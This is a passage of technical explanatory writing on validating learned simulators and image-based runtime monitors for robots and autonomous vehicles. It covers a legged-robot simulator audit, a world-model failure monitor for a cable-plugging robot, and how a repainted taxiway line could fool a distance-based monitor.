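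The choice of recordings can cause the same problem. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined learned simulators for the walking robot ANYmal D. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls. Controllers trained inside models with a single prediction network fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by those models, but in all 80 episodes run outside them. Training had led the controllers into situations where the model overestimated how well they would do.

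The taxiing images avoid part of this problem because they include views from beyond the runway's edges and at steep angles, but Katz and colleagues did not sample weather or surface markings in the same way.

For the small rover that followed a taped track, simulated failures again predicted real behavior much better than safe simulated runs did. Engineers can check a predicted failure by recreating the scene with the real vehicle, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that no failure exists.

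### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A monitor checks the camera images while the vehicle is moving and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble those from normal operation. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built one for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their world model, trained only on successful runs, predicts the next camera images and joint readings at each moment, along with the uncertainty of its predictions. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on other successful runs.

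The monitor flagged 95.1% of failed runs and correctly passed 87.9% of normal ones, so about one normal run in eight caused a false alarm. These rates are averages over repeated choices of the calibration runs, and the test included only nine failures and seven normal runs. A human operator steered the robot remotely, so the failures did not come from a neural controller. An alarm at any point in a run counted, so the rates don't show how much time there would have been to react. In one example, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable.

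Such a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions, which are not always dangerous. Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, may set it off. Their threshold also depends on the runs being exchangeable, so the false-alarm rate may change with the lighting, hardware or operator.

If the proof for a vehicle covers generated images, a monitor could allow automatic steering only in conditions like those in the training images. The vehicle would then need a safe response to the monitor's alarm, such as stopping, and enough time to carry it out. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's warnings came too late or not at all.

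A monitor could also use the generator to measure the distance from each camera image to the nearest generated one. The recall metric uses this distance at a known state. In service the true state is unknown, so the monitor would have to search over all states and could accept an image because it matches a generated view from the wrong position. Suppose fresh paint hides the centreline and puts a similar line 3 m to the left. The image may closely match a generated view from 3 m further to the right, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Comparing successive images could catch the sudden jump in apparent position, because an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would have to point about 37° off course to move 3 m sideways in one second. A false line that drifted slowly away from the true one would pass this check too.
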